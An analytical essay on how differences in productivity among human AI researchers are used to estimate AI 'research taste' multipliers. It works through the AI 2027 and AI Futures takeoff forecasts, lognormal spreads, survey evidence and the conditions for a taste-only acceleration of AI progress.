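# Differences in productivity between human researchers as evidence for AI research taste multipliers

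## What a research taste multiplier is and how human differences could measure it

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing correct conclusions from the results. It is distinct from skill at carrying out the experiments, since an excellent programmer can spend a year building the wrong thing. Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) quantify taste with a taste multiplier, which is how many times as much progress per experiment a researcher, human or AI, makes as a reference researcher, usually the median one at a leading AI company.

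When forecasters built models around the research taste multiplier in 2025, they had no AI with better judgement than the best human researchers, so they could not measure how much such judgement helps, but they could compare human researchers. If the best researchers get several times more out of an experiment than the median researcher does, then good judgement can multiply an experiment's value by at least that much, and an AI with better judgement than any human might multiply it further.

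### Why experiments are scarce

AI companies improve their systems partly by using more computing power ("compute") and partly by using better algorithms and data to get more out of the compute they have. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on these software improvements because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take a long time to produce in quantity.

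Researchers find better software largely by trying things out. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month in which several teams share whatever compute the main training run leaves over. Each team debugs its ideas in tiny runs, tests the better ones in a small training run about once a week, and scales up the most promising until a few go into the main run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest also paid for synthetic data and for models that were never released, but experiments still cost more than the final training runs.

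Compute limits what researchers can try. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a human. Even with 900 times the mental labour, the interviewers concluded, compute for experiments would probably hold progress back. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes compute as a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

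### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection, which covers thinking up ideas, deciding which to try first and interpreting the results, and experiment implementation, which covers coding, running and monitoring. The research group Epoch AI uses a finer scheme with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Taste belongs mostly to deciding, designing and analyzing. OpenAI used Epoch's scheme to classify the work of its coding agents. It found that its researchers gave agents more work of every kind between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

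*TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt by Mahajan and colleagues to test language models for research taste, separates strategic taste, which is picking a problem worth solving, from tactical taste, which is designing an informative experiment and interpreting an ambiguous result. Someone could be very good at one and poor at the other.

A hypothetical lab has compute for 20 experiments a month and a long list of candidate ideas, one in ten of which would improve its model. Ann picks ideas more or less at random, so on average two of her 20 experiments test a good idea. Because the results are noisy, she mistakes half of the good ideas for failures and adds one improvement a month to the model. Ben has better hunches, so one in five of his picks is good. He tests four good ideas a month and recognises three of them from the results. He gets three improvements from the same 20 experiments,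 so his taste multiplier relative to Ann is 3. Choosing better ideas contributes a factor of 2, and interpreting results better contributes a factor of 1.5.

Ann could match him by running 60 experiments a month, which would take three times the compute. If the laboratory's processors are already in constant use, coding faster would not help her. Even with an assistant who writes her code in a tenth of the time, she would still run 20 experiments a month and find one improvement.

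In this laboratory all good ideas are equally good, which is unrealistic. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of notes for an early simulation by Lifland, allows them to differ. The simulation has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, and a team with taste T draws T of them at random and runs the one with the best payoff for the time it takes. How much this helps depends on how payoffs are distributed in the pool. Suppose all experiments take equally long and their payoffs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The best of ten draws is then worth on average 1.8 times a single random draw, and the ratio stays below 2 however many experiments the team draws. If the payoffs follow an exponential distribution instead, with many small ones and a few large, the best of ten is worth on average 2.9 times a random draw and the best of a hundred 5.2 times. So a T of 10 does not give a taste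 multiplier of 10, and the size of the multiplier depends partly on how much experiments in the field differ in value.

Better selection helps real research software, at least modestly. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) worked with an AI agent that can propose far more candidate solutions than it can run. When they added a language model to predict which candidates were most promising, the agent's average score on a set of machine learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711. When the predictor could also run small pilot experiments, the score reached 0.729. These gains in score do not convert directly into a multiplier on compute.

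Taste and implementation are harder to separate in a company than in the invented laboratory. Good programmers also save compute, by catching a bug before it ruins a run or by stopping a hopeless run early, and Kokotajlo and Lifland count such savings among the benefits of automated coding. The number of experiments isn't really fixed either. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month since the company began counting in January 2025, though its compute had also grown. Measuring progress per experiment also misses the excellent taste of a researcher who gets the same answer from a run a tenth of the size.

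One way around this is to measure compute instead of counting experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a human or an AI a fixed research problem and lets them only describe experiments, which the same coding agent implements for everyone. By this measure, a researcher who reaches a given score in half the computing time on the same hardware has twice the taste. Halving the time is different from halving the hardware. Someone with extra time can study one batch of results before planning the next, whereas extra processors only make each batch larger. Since the problem is given, *TasteVal* doesn't measure skill at finding problems.

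### The top-to-median ratio

The usual measure of differences between researchers is the top-to-median ratio, which divides the output or taste of the best researcher in a stated group by that of the median researcher. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts, applies this ratio to the value of each selected experiment. In its model, the ratio is one of three quantities that determine whether improvements in taste alone could make AI progress keep accelerating.

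A ratio of this kind means little unless the reader knows the comparison group and what "best" refers to. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a frontier AI company has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. If they are right, a researcher at such a company with 3 times the taste of the median colleague has 9 to 30 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. "Best" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the top tenth of a department or the one outstanding person in a company of thousands.

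To extrapolate from one percentile or group to another, forecasters must assume a shape for the whole distribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a lognormal, a skewed distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply. Research plausibly works this way, since an experiment is useful only if the idea is good, the design tests it and the researcher reads the result correctly. Somebody who is 20% better than the median at each of five such steps is about 2.5 times as productive (1.2^5).

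The conversion from spread to ratio is short. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of taste, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which a researcher stands above the median on that logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the researcher's taste then exceeds the median's by z times σ, and undoing the logarithm gives the ratio R:

R = exp(z × σ)

At a σ of 0.5, the 99th percentile (z = 2.33) is about 3.2 times the median and the 99.9th (z = 3.09) is about 4.7 times the median. These are roughly the best of 100 people and the best of 1,000. If a company grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 of the same quality, its top-to-median ratio should therefore rise by almost half just because it has more researchers.

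Forecasters also use the formula in reverse to estimate σ from how much better the best researcher is than the median, so they need to specify the size of the group "best" refers to. Suppose colleagues agree that the best researcher they know is 3 times as good as the median. Then σ is 0.47 if they mean the best of 100 researchers, and 0.36 if they mean the best of 1,000. This small difference in σ roughly doubles the multiplier, from 8.4 to 17, for a researcher six standard deviations above the median, a level that only about one person in a billion would reach.

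Selective hiring can also make differences in taste look smaller than they are across the field. Suppose taste across a field is lognormal with a σ of 0.5, and a company hires evenly from the top tenth. Its median employee is at the field's 95th percentile, with 2.3 times the taste of the field's median. A researcher at the field's 99.9th percentile would be at the company's 99th, with 4.7 times the taste of the field's median but only 2.1 times that of the company's. Applying the formula to the company alone would give a σ of 0.31. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect such a cutoff because pay at AI companies differs much less between the median and the bottom than between the median and the top. They did not have time to include it in their forecast.

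The main alternative to the lognormal is the power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. (Lotka's law, on how many papers scientists publish, is the classic example from research.) Under a power law each tenfold step in rarity multiplies taste by the same factor, however far out one goes. Under a lognormal the factor shrinks with each step. The two can look much alike across most of a population and part company only at the extreme. Here are both, matched so that they agree at the 99th percentile:

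| Rank of the researcher | Ratio to median, lognormal (σ = 0.5) | Ratio to median, power law |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 | 12.6 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.8 | 49 |

### Four questions for any human evidence

Evidence on how much researchers differ includes what people inside AI laboratories believe, what their employers pay, counts of papers and citations, what happens after a leading scientist dies, and tests under common conditions. Four questions apply to every figure from these sources.

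Studies of researcher productivity have measured papers, citations, salaries and colleagues' opinions. These are related to progress per experiment but don't measure it directly. A scientist who publishes four times as many papers as the median may have run four times as many experiments, in which case their taste multiplier is 1.

A productivity ratio depends on who was in the sample. A ratio from an entire discipline includes part-timers and people who published once and left, so it cannot be used unadjusted in a model whose reference point is the median employee of a leading AI company.

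Differences in output between researchers can reflect resources and luck as well as judgement. Luck alone can produce large ratios. Suppose a hundred copies of Ann worked in identical laboratories, each running 20 experiments a month, and each experiment had a 5% chance of producing an improvement that reaches the model. In any one month the median copy would have one improvement and the luckiest would probably have four or more, a top-to-median ratio of at least 4 among people with exactly the same taste. Over a year the ratio would fall to about 1.7, because luck partly averages out. Differences in resources need not average out, because a scientist with an early success may get more money and better colleagues, which make further success more likely.

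The largest multipliers in the forecasts are for AI systems well beyond the best human, but data on people cannot show whether the pattern continues that far. A lognormal and a power law that match at the top 1% already differ more than fourfold at one in a million, and whichever curve fits humans might not hold for a mind better than all of them.

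## How two 2025 takeoff models turn a human spread into a multiplier

Two 2025 forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, use differences between human researchers to estimate how much AI could speed up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland published the first in April as part of *AI 2027*. In December, they and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replaced it with a more detailed simulation. The April forecast multiplies together a handful of survey answers and guesses, so anyone can follow it with a calculator. In the December model, the differences between researchers set one parameter among many, and their effect is harder to see.

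### From 25x to 2,000x in the April forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland give each of four milestones an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone.

| Milestone | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Matches the best human AI researcher, taste included | 25 |
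| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceeds the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

At the first three milestones, the AI also works 30 times faster than a human, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers.

To get dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next without more computing power, then divide that time by the multiplier. They estimate 19 years for the step from SAR to SIAR. That work would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the step, and their simulation gives a median of 0.3 years.

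The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses three methods to estimate its 25x multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). One method multiplies together the gains from everything such an AI would improve. These gains include the superhuman coder's factor of 5, a factor of 1.5 to 5 for better taste, and a factor of 2 to 8 for the extra taste that comes from having so many researchers thinking. The forecast sets aside the product, 417, as intuitively too high.

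Another method builds up the SAR step by step from an ordinary company:

- Every employee works 30 times faster. Experiments still take as long as before, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of subjective time. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut researchers to 22% of their accelerated pace, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7.
- The company gets 30 times as many workers, which adds a factor of 3. They could watch experiments as they run, stop the hopeless ones early and put more thought into each design.
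- Everyone becomes as competent as the best researcher, which adds a factor of 2.5.
- The AIs are mostly copies of one another and share blind spots, which takes away roughly half of the gain.

The result is 26. The remaining method starts from Forethought's interviews, in which researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if each employee were replaced with 30 faster copies. Their estimates ranged from 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric average of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because the question covered all AI progress, and about half of that comes from more training compute, which they leave out. They then multiply by 2.5 again, to make every copy as good as the best researcher, which gives about 25 (24 in their simulation).

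They were surprised at how closely these two methods agreed. But both include the same factor of 2.5, and without it each would give about 10.

For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the survey behind that factor. They had asked a few researchers at AI companies how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best researcher, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for taste alone. They use the lower figure because they expect engineering to no longer be scarce by this stage. An SIAR is defined as being above the best human by twice the gap between median and best, so they multiply by 3.25 twice. This gives 10.6, which they round to 10, and 25 times 10 is 250. If they had used 6.25 instead, the SIAR's multiplier would have been almost 1,000x.

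The last step is rougher. They estimate that superintelligence is another 1.25 jumps of this size beyond the SIAR, which would multiply progress by about 18 (10^1.25). They expect diminishing returns, so they reduce this to 8, which gives a total multiplier of 2,000 (250 × 8).

The SIAR figure is sensitive to the ratio because the ratio is squared. The table below repeats the calculation for other ratios; all but the forecast's own 3.25 are new calculations. The middle column changes only the squared term. However, a smaller human spread should also shrink the factor of 2.5, which is the square root of 6.25, so the last column uses the same ratio in both steps. The SAR's multiplier in that column is therefore 10 times the square root of the ratio.

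| Top-to-median ratio | SIAR multiplier with the SAR held at 25x | SIAR multiplier if the ratio also sets the SAR's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56 | 28 |
| 2 | 100 | 57 |
| 3.25 | 264 (250 after rounding) | 190 |
| 5 | 625 | 559 |

The ratio affects the dates much less. Humans alone would need 19 years to get from the SAR to the SIAR. If the SAR's multiplier stays at 25x and the multiplier then rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of human work, the SIAR arrives about 0.5 years after the SAR when its multiplier is 56, and 0.2 years after when it is 625. Most of that time passes early, while the multiplier is still near 25. In this forecast, the human spread therefore mainly affects how powerful the AI is at the end of the step.

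### Making everyone as good as the best

The human spread enters the SAR's multiplier only through the factor of 2.5, which involves a large adjustment. The survey compared a company of all median researchers with a company of all best researchers. A real company has a mix of researchers, so it should fall between the two. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it is exactly halfway on a multiplicative scale. The real company then makes 2.5 times as much progress as the all-median one, and the all-best company makes 2.5 times as much as the real one.

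Simple averaging gives a very different answer. Suppose taste is lognormal and the best researcher, at the 99.9th percentile, has 6.25 times the taste of the median. σ is then 0.59. The mean of a lognormal distribution exceeds its median by a factor that depends only on σ:

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2) = 1.19

If every researcher contributed only their own taste, the real company would make 1.2 times as much progress as the all-median one. Replacing everyone with the best researcher would then speed up the real company 5.2 times, or 4.6 times if "best" means the best of 100 people instead of 1,000. Using 5.2 instead of 2.5 would roughly double the SAR's multiplier, to 52, and every later multiplier too.

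If 2.5 is right, the most likely reason is that the best researchers already guide the others, so their taste affects many more experiments than their own. If they choose about 26% of the company's experiments and colleagues of median taste choose the rest, the company reaches 2.5 times the level it would reach if everyone had median taste. That share seems plausible in a company where a few senior people decide which projects get compute, but Kokotajlo and Lifland don't give evidence for it.

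The more influence the best researchers have, the less an AI adds by matching them. If they already chose every experiment, the company would make 6.25 times the progress of a company of median researchers, and raising everyone else to their level would add nothing, though an AI with better taste than theirs would still help.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the same question by making a company worse. They describe three companies with equal total compute:

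| Company | Working time | Workforce | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | All at the level of today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | The usual mixture |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All at the level of today's best |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has automated its research. SlowCorp would presumably get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its own year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks much like the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also bring a speedup of at least 10x, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20x.

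The argument is aimed at people who expect automated researchers to achieve little because compute would hold them back. SlowCorp has as much compute as NormalCorp, so anyone who thinks compute mostly determines progress should expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well, but few people expect this.

Because extra workers help less in a large company, Greenblatt and Lifland multiply the workforce by 5 in the first step and by 50 in the second. They assume that output rises as the 0.7 power of the workforce in the smaller company and as the 0.3 power in the larger one, so each step multiplies output by about 3 (5^0.7 and 50^0.3).

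Quality is harder to balance, as they acknowledge. SlowCorp loses its best researchers but keeps its median, whereas AutomatedCorp keeps its best and raises everybody else. If a few excellent people matter a great deal and additional ones matter little, losing them would hurt more than copying them would help. The survey's ratio of 6.25 shows how much depends on this:

| How individual taste adds up | Cost of falling to all median | Gain from rising to all best |
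|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes equally (simple average) | 1.2x | 5.2x |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's halfway rule | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| The best choose every experiment | 6.25x | None |

The two steps are equal only under the halfway rule. SlowCorp's troubles would understate what better researchers can add under averaging, and overstate it if the best researchers already decide everything. Greenblatt and Lifland also considered shifting everyone by the same amount, so that SlowCorp's best researcher would only match today's median and AutomatedCorp's best would be far beyond any human. They decided against this because it is harder to picture, and because they expect the first automated researchers to resemble many copies of the best human more than the full human range.

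Another possible asymmetry is that companies may already balance their spending on staff and compute so that losing staff would hurt but adding them would do little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this because research compute grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, so today's balance can't be very special. They imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours and no better than our median. These aliens could make the same argument, and they would wrongly conclude that they had little to gain from becoming like us.

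The comparison helps expose inconsistent intuitions, but it can't establish a multiplier of 10 or 20, because the tenfold gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is itself a guess.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and taste as separate abilities. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, and taste multiplies the value of each one:

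research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Compute soon limits the gains from better coding alone. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research in the model by a factor of only about 15. Taste has no such bottleneck until it nears its own limit, so Lifland expects that a very fast takeoff would come mostly from taste.

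Human taste in the model is lognormal. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so σ is 0.42. The formula that converts a human spread into a ratio also gives the taste of an AI that stands s standard deviations above the human median:

taste = exp(0.42 × s)

Each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) raises s by a fixed amount. With the published median parameters, that amount is about 1.35 standard deviations, which multiplies taste by 1.8. At that rate, an AI with the median researcher's taste would need about 200 times as much effective compute to match the best of 1,000 researchers.

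The SAR here is a weaker milestone than in April. It must match a research staff whose members are all as good as the best researcher, but it no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous as well. The SIAR is defined in standard deviations. The best of 1,000 researchers is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and an SIAR must be three times as far above it, at 9.3. Its taste would therefore be 3.7 cubed, or 51 times the median researcher's. That is 14 times the best human's, compared with 10 times in the April forecast. The model also caps taste, so gains at this level are somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

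A company's taste is the mean across its researchers, human and AI, and the AI replaces every human whose taste is worse than its own. Early gains are therefore small. With no AI, the mean is 1.09. An AI with the median researcher's taste would replace half the staff but raise the mean only to 1.23. An AI as good as the best researcher would raise it to 3.7, which is 3.4 times the original mean.

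Thomas Kwa, who discussed the model with its developers, objected to the averaging. In the model, the top 0.3% of researchers supply only about 1% of the company's taste, though in reality they can set research directions for everyone else. Lifland replied that the team had meant to replace the mean with something else but ran out of time. A realistic version would be considerably more complicated, because it would have to track how much experiment compute each human or AI controls. The model also leaves out the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other.

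Kwa's objection concerns the same assumption as the factor of 2.5. Under the April forecast's halfway rule, with a ratio of 3.7, an AI that matched the best researcher would multiply the company's taste by 1.9 instead of 3.4. Lifland contributed to both models, which differ by almost a factor of two on this point. Once AI does all the research, however, the company's taste is the AI's taste under either rule. Averaging therefore affects the size of the jump at automation, but not whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards.

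### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

The AI Futures Project calls a lasting acceleration of this kind a taste-only singularity. It means that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even with no extra compute and no better coding. Two numbers decide whether it happens, and Lifland calls them M and β (beta):

- M is how much taste improves with software. When software becomes ten times more efficient, taste grows by a factor of 10^M.
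- β is how hard the efficiency is to achieve. Making software ten times more efficient requires the total amount of research ever done, which Lifland calls the research stock, to grow by a factor of 10^β.

The published medians are 0.248 for M and 0.315 for β. At these values, a tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies taste by 1.8 but requires 2.1 times the research stock, so better taste does not quite offset the increase in research required.

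The effect on speed follows in three steps. To double taste, software must become about 16 times more efficient, because 16^0.248 is roughly 2. That requires 2.4 times the research stock, since 16^0.315 is about 2.4. After the doubling, research accumulates twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2.4 times as much new research as the last one did. It therefore takes 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 times as long. The project calls this ratio b:

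b = 2^(β/M − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. Under the formula, b approaches the model's minimum of 0.5 as M becomes very large. The April forecast had a b between 0.64 and 0.78. In the December model, b falls below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

The human spread enters through M. Lifland explained in the interview that the team splits M into the spread of taste among humans, which comes mostly from surveys, and the speed at which AI moves through the human range. They estimate the speed from other fields in which AI has already passed through that range. If AI keeps gaining 1.35 standard deviations for every tenfold rise in effective compute, M is proportional to the logarithm of the top-to-median ratio R:

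M = 0.248 × ln R / ln 3.7

The table applies this to several ratios. Only the b for a ratio of 3.7 is the AI Futures Project's own figure. The rest are new calculations, which ignore the limit on taste and keep β fixed. Keeping β fixed is reasonable because the team estimates it from past software progress, during which human taste hardly changed.

| Ratio at the 99.9th percentile | Gain in software efficiency that doubles taste | b | Time for five doublings, if the first takes one year |
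|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195x | 2.6 | 77 years |
| 3.7 | 16x | 1.2 | 7.5 years |
| 5.3 | 9x | 1.0 | 5 years |
| 10 | 5x | 0.8 | 3.5 years |
| 31 | 3x | 0.7 | 2.8 years |

The last column understates the differences, since a higher ratio also shortens the first doubling. Better taste alone soon stops producing much acceleration at a ratio of 2, but produces a singularity at a ratio of 10.

The turning point is 5.3 because, in the median case, the research stock must grow 5.3-fold while AI progresses from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's. If the best researcher has more than 5.3 times the median researcher's taste, taste grows by a larger factor than the stock, and progress accelerates.

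The survey answers behind the April forecast fall on both sides of this line. A ratio of 3.25, for taste alone, gives a b of 1.3, while 6.25, for research ability as a whole, gives 0.94. The value of b depends just as much on what "best" means in the survey question, which is ambiguous. If 3.7 described the best of 100 researchers instead of the best of 1,000, the ratio at the 99.9th percentile would be 5.7 and b would be 0.97. That could change the median forecast from no taste-only singularity to a slight one.

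Yet the human spread accounts for little of the difference between the April and December results. The ratio would have to be about 31 for the spread alone to bring b down to 0.7. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to how quickly AI taste improves. In one worked example from April, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI matches the median researcher once humanity has done ten years' worth of research, and the best researcher after five more. The stock grows only 1.5-fold between those points, so any ratio above 1.5 would have been enough for acceleration, compared with the 5.3 that the December model requires.

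Takeoff can still be fast with a b above 1, because compute growth and better coding also contribute in the December model. In that model, takeoff has a 38% chance of being at least as fast as the median of the April forecast. The share of simulations with a b below 1 is also 38%, but it is a different quantity. In the interview, Lifland put the median time from an AI that can replace all of a company's coders to superintelligence at two years.

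For comparison, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and software engineering as one skill. METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses this model to forecast when AI will automate research, but not what happens afterwards. METR warns that takeoff could be faster than the model suggests if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

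### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

Tom Davidson, who built an influential 2023 model of takeoff speeds, used the April survey to check his own model's estimate of how much faster research goes when effective training compute rises tenfold and all of the gain goes into smarter AI researchers, with no increase in their number. His model implied a factor of 4. He got 2.2 when he combined the survey's ratio of 6.25 with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one.

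Davidson first used 2.5 instead of 6.25 and got only 1.5. A reader pointed out that 2.5 compares the best researchers with a real company's mix of researchers, while the calculation needed a comparison with the median. Because 2.5 is the square root of 6.25, the correction squared the result, raising it from 1.5 to about 2.2.

With a ratio of 6.25 and a gain of 2.2 per tenfold increase in compute, AI needs a little over two tenfold increases to get from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's. The AI Futures Model's parameters imply 2.3. The two calculations therefore give about the same compute gap between the median and the best, and differ mainly in how much more productive the best researcher is.

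Substituting each gain into the December model, with β kept at 0.315, shows what is at stake:

| Source of the estimate | Faster research per tenfold effective compute | b |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, median parameters | 1.8x | 1.2 |
| Davidson's check against the survey | 2.2x | 0.95 |
| Davidson's own model | 4x | 0.7 |

The comparison is rough because Davidson's figures cover overall research ability, while the model's cover only taste. Davidson's figures imply anything from no taste-only singularity to one about as strong as in the April forecast.

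Davidson took the gap between 2.2 and 4 as a sign that his model might give too much weight to smarter researchers. He also saw reasons to distrust the 2.2. Combined with his other assumptions, it would mean that doubling the compute used to train an AI helps research less than running twice as many copies of the old AI, which he found implausible. Greenblatt also seems to have assumed that some of the extra compute goes into running more copies and making them think faster. If all of it went into making them smarter, the gain would be above 2.2.

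### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project has since changed its coding automation forecasts far more than its treatment of taste. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had seen AI systems complete longer programming tasks sooner than they expected. Kokotajlo also made minor changes to the takeoff parameters that made takeoff slightly faster. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute coding automation requires, using AI companies' revenue and how much AI already speeds up their researchers. By November, the AI Futures Project expected the intelligence explosion in 2027, as in the original scenario.

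Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the most important unknown for a fast takeoff was how quickly AI gains taste as its general capabilities improve, and that almost nobody had studied this publicly. Better measurements of AI would improve the estimate of that input to M. The other input is the spread among human researchers, which the team still estimates mostly by asking people at AI companies.

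## What AI laboratories say about their best researchers and what they pay them

For the April forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a survey, conversations with researchers and salary differences to judge how widely research taste varies among humans. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of the December model's parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

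### Surveys of eight and twelve people

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland questioned eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The two had guessed beforehand that a company where everyone was as good as the best would progress 4x as fast as one where everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25x overall and 3.25x for experiment selection alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else. The eight apparently thought that the best researchers stand out more for judgement than for engineering.

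The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth. A median of 3.25 could come from middle answers of 3 and 3.5, or of 1.5 and 5. Even if the eight people had been a random sample of researchers at these companies, there would be only a 71% chance that the median view of all such researchers lay between the third and sixth answers, and a 93% chance that it lay between the second and seventh.

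They were not a random sample, and friends of people who forecast a fast takeoff may well think more highly of research talent than their colleagues do. Forethought's interviewers also recruited through their own professional networks, and thought their five interviewees best represented researchers who expect fairly fast progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

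The survey question can also be read in different ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the answers as applying to a fixed compute budget, but their paraphrase of the question doesn't mention compute. A respondent who assumed that a better company would also attract more compute would have given too high a figure for taste. "As good as the best" could mean copies of one outstanding person or the best specialist in every role. A company of excellent researchers might also gain less than its members' individual taste suggests, because many of them would have the same good idea.

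Nobody has seen either company in the question. The nearest thing to a company made up only of the best researchers is probably a startup that recruits from the top of a larger one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, hired 20 OpenAI employees before announcing a rival company in February 2025, according to Reuters. But a startup has a different compute budget and different goals, so comparing its progress with OpenAI's would be weak evidence about taste.

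Employees can see their colleagues' track records, but these depend on resources as well as taste. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that he chose the company because it was willing to put people and compute behind the work that excited him. Comparing his results with a median colleague's would therefore also mean comparing the people and compute behind them. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher spent more than $600 a day on running AI agents and the 90th percentile more than $7,000, a ratio of almost 12. In the December model, a researcher at the 90th percentile has only 1.7 times the median's taste. The two percentiles may not describe the same people, but if the researchers with the best taste also use the most agents, their colleagues will find it hard to tell how much of their success comes from taste.

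The AI Futures Project later obtained answers from 12 people, which Lifland used to address Thomas Kwa's question of whether taste rises exponentially with standard deviations above the human median. Lifland compared taste's growth rate per standard deviation between the median and the top researcher with its rate between the 90th percentile and the top. The two rates are equal if taste is lognormally distributed. The median ratio between them was 1.01 when "top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 when it meant the best of 100. The growth rate therefore looks about constant across the upper half, though Lifland advised treating the result very cautiously.

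However, twelve guesses can hardly show whether taste follows a lognormal or a power law. If the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, the 90th percentile would have 1.7 times the median under a lognormal and 1.4 times under a power law. Few people could say which figure fits their colleagues better. The check also covers taste only up to the level of the best human, far below that of the model's superintelligent AI researcher.

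### How far self-reports can miss

People misjudge even their own productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics, how much AI tools increased their speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and the value of their work (how much more useful work they produced). The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected this gap because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data.

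Wording affected the answers even among the questions about value, as two that METR had designed to produce roughly equivalent answers did not. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR trial in which 16 developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents reported gains in value of at least 10x on two or more questions. METR could examine public work that two of them had done with AI, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

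These respondents were describing their own recent work, which is easier than describing an imaginary company, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's eight had to do. The error could go either way, since a company full of excellent researchers might choose more valuable projects as well as work faster. Still, METR's respondents put speed at 1.5 to 2.1 times value. If the estimate of 3.25x for taste is too high by the same factor, the true figure is between 1.5 and 2.2, and at a ratio of 2 the December model produces little acceleration from taste alone.

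METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity instead of individual contributors. The best people to ask about research taste might be the managers who divide compute among teams. They see many proposals, including ones they reject, and learn what the approved ones produced.

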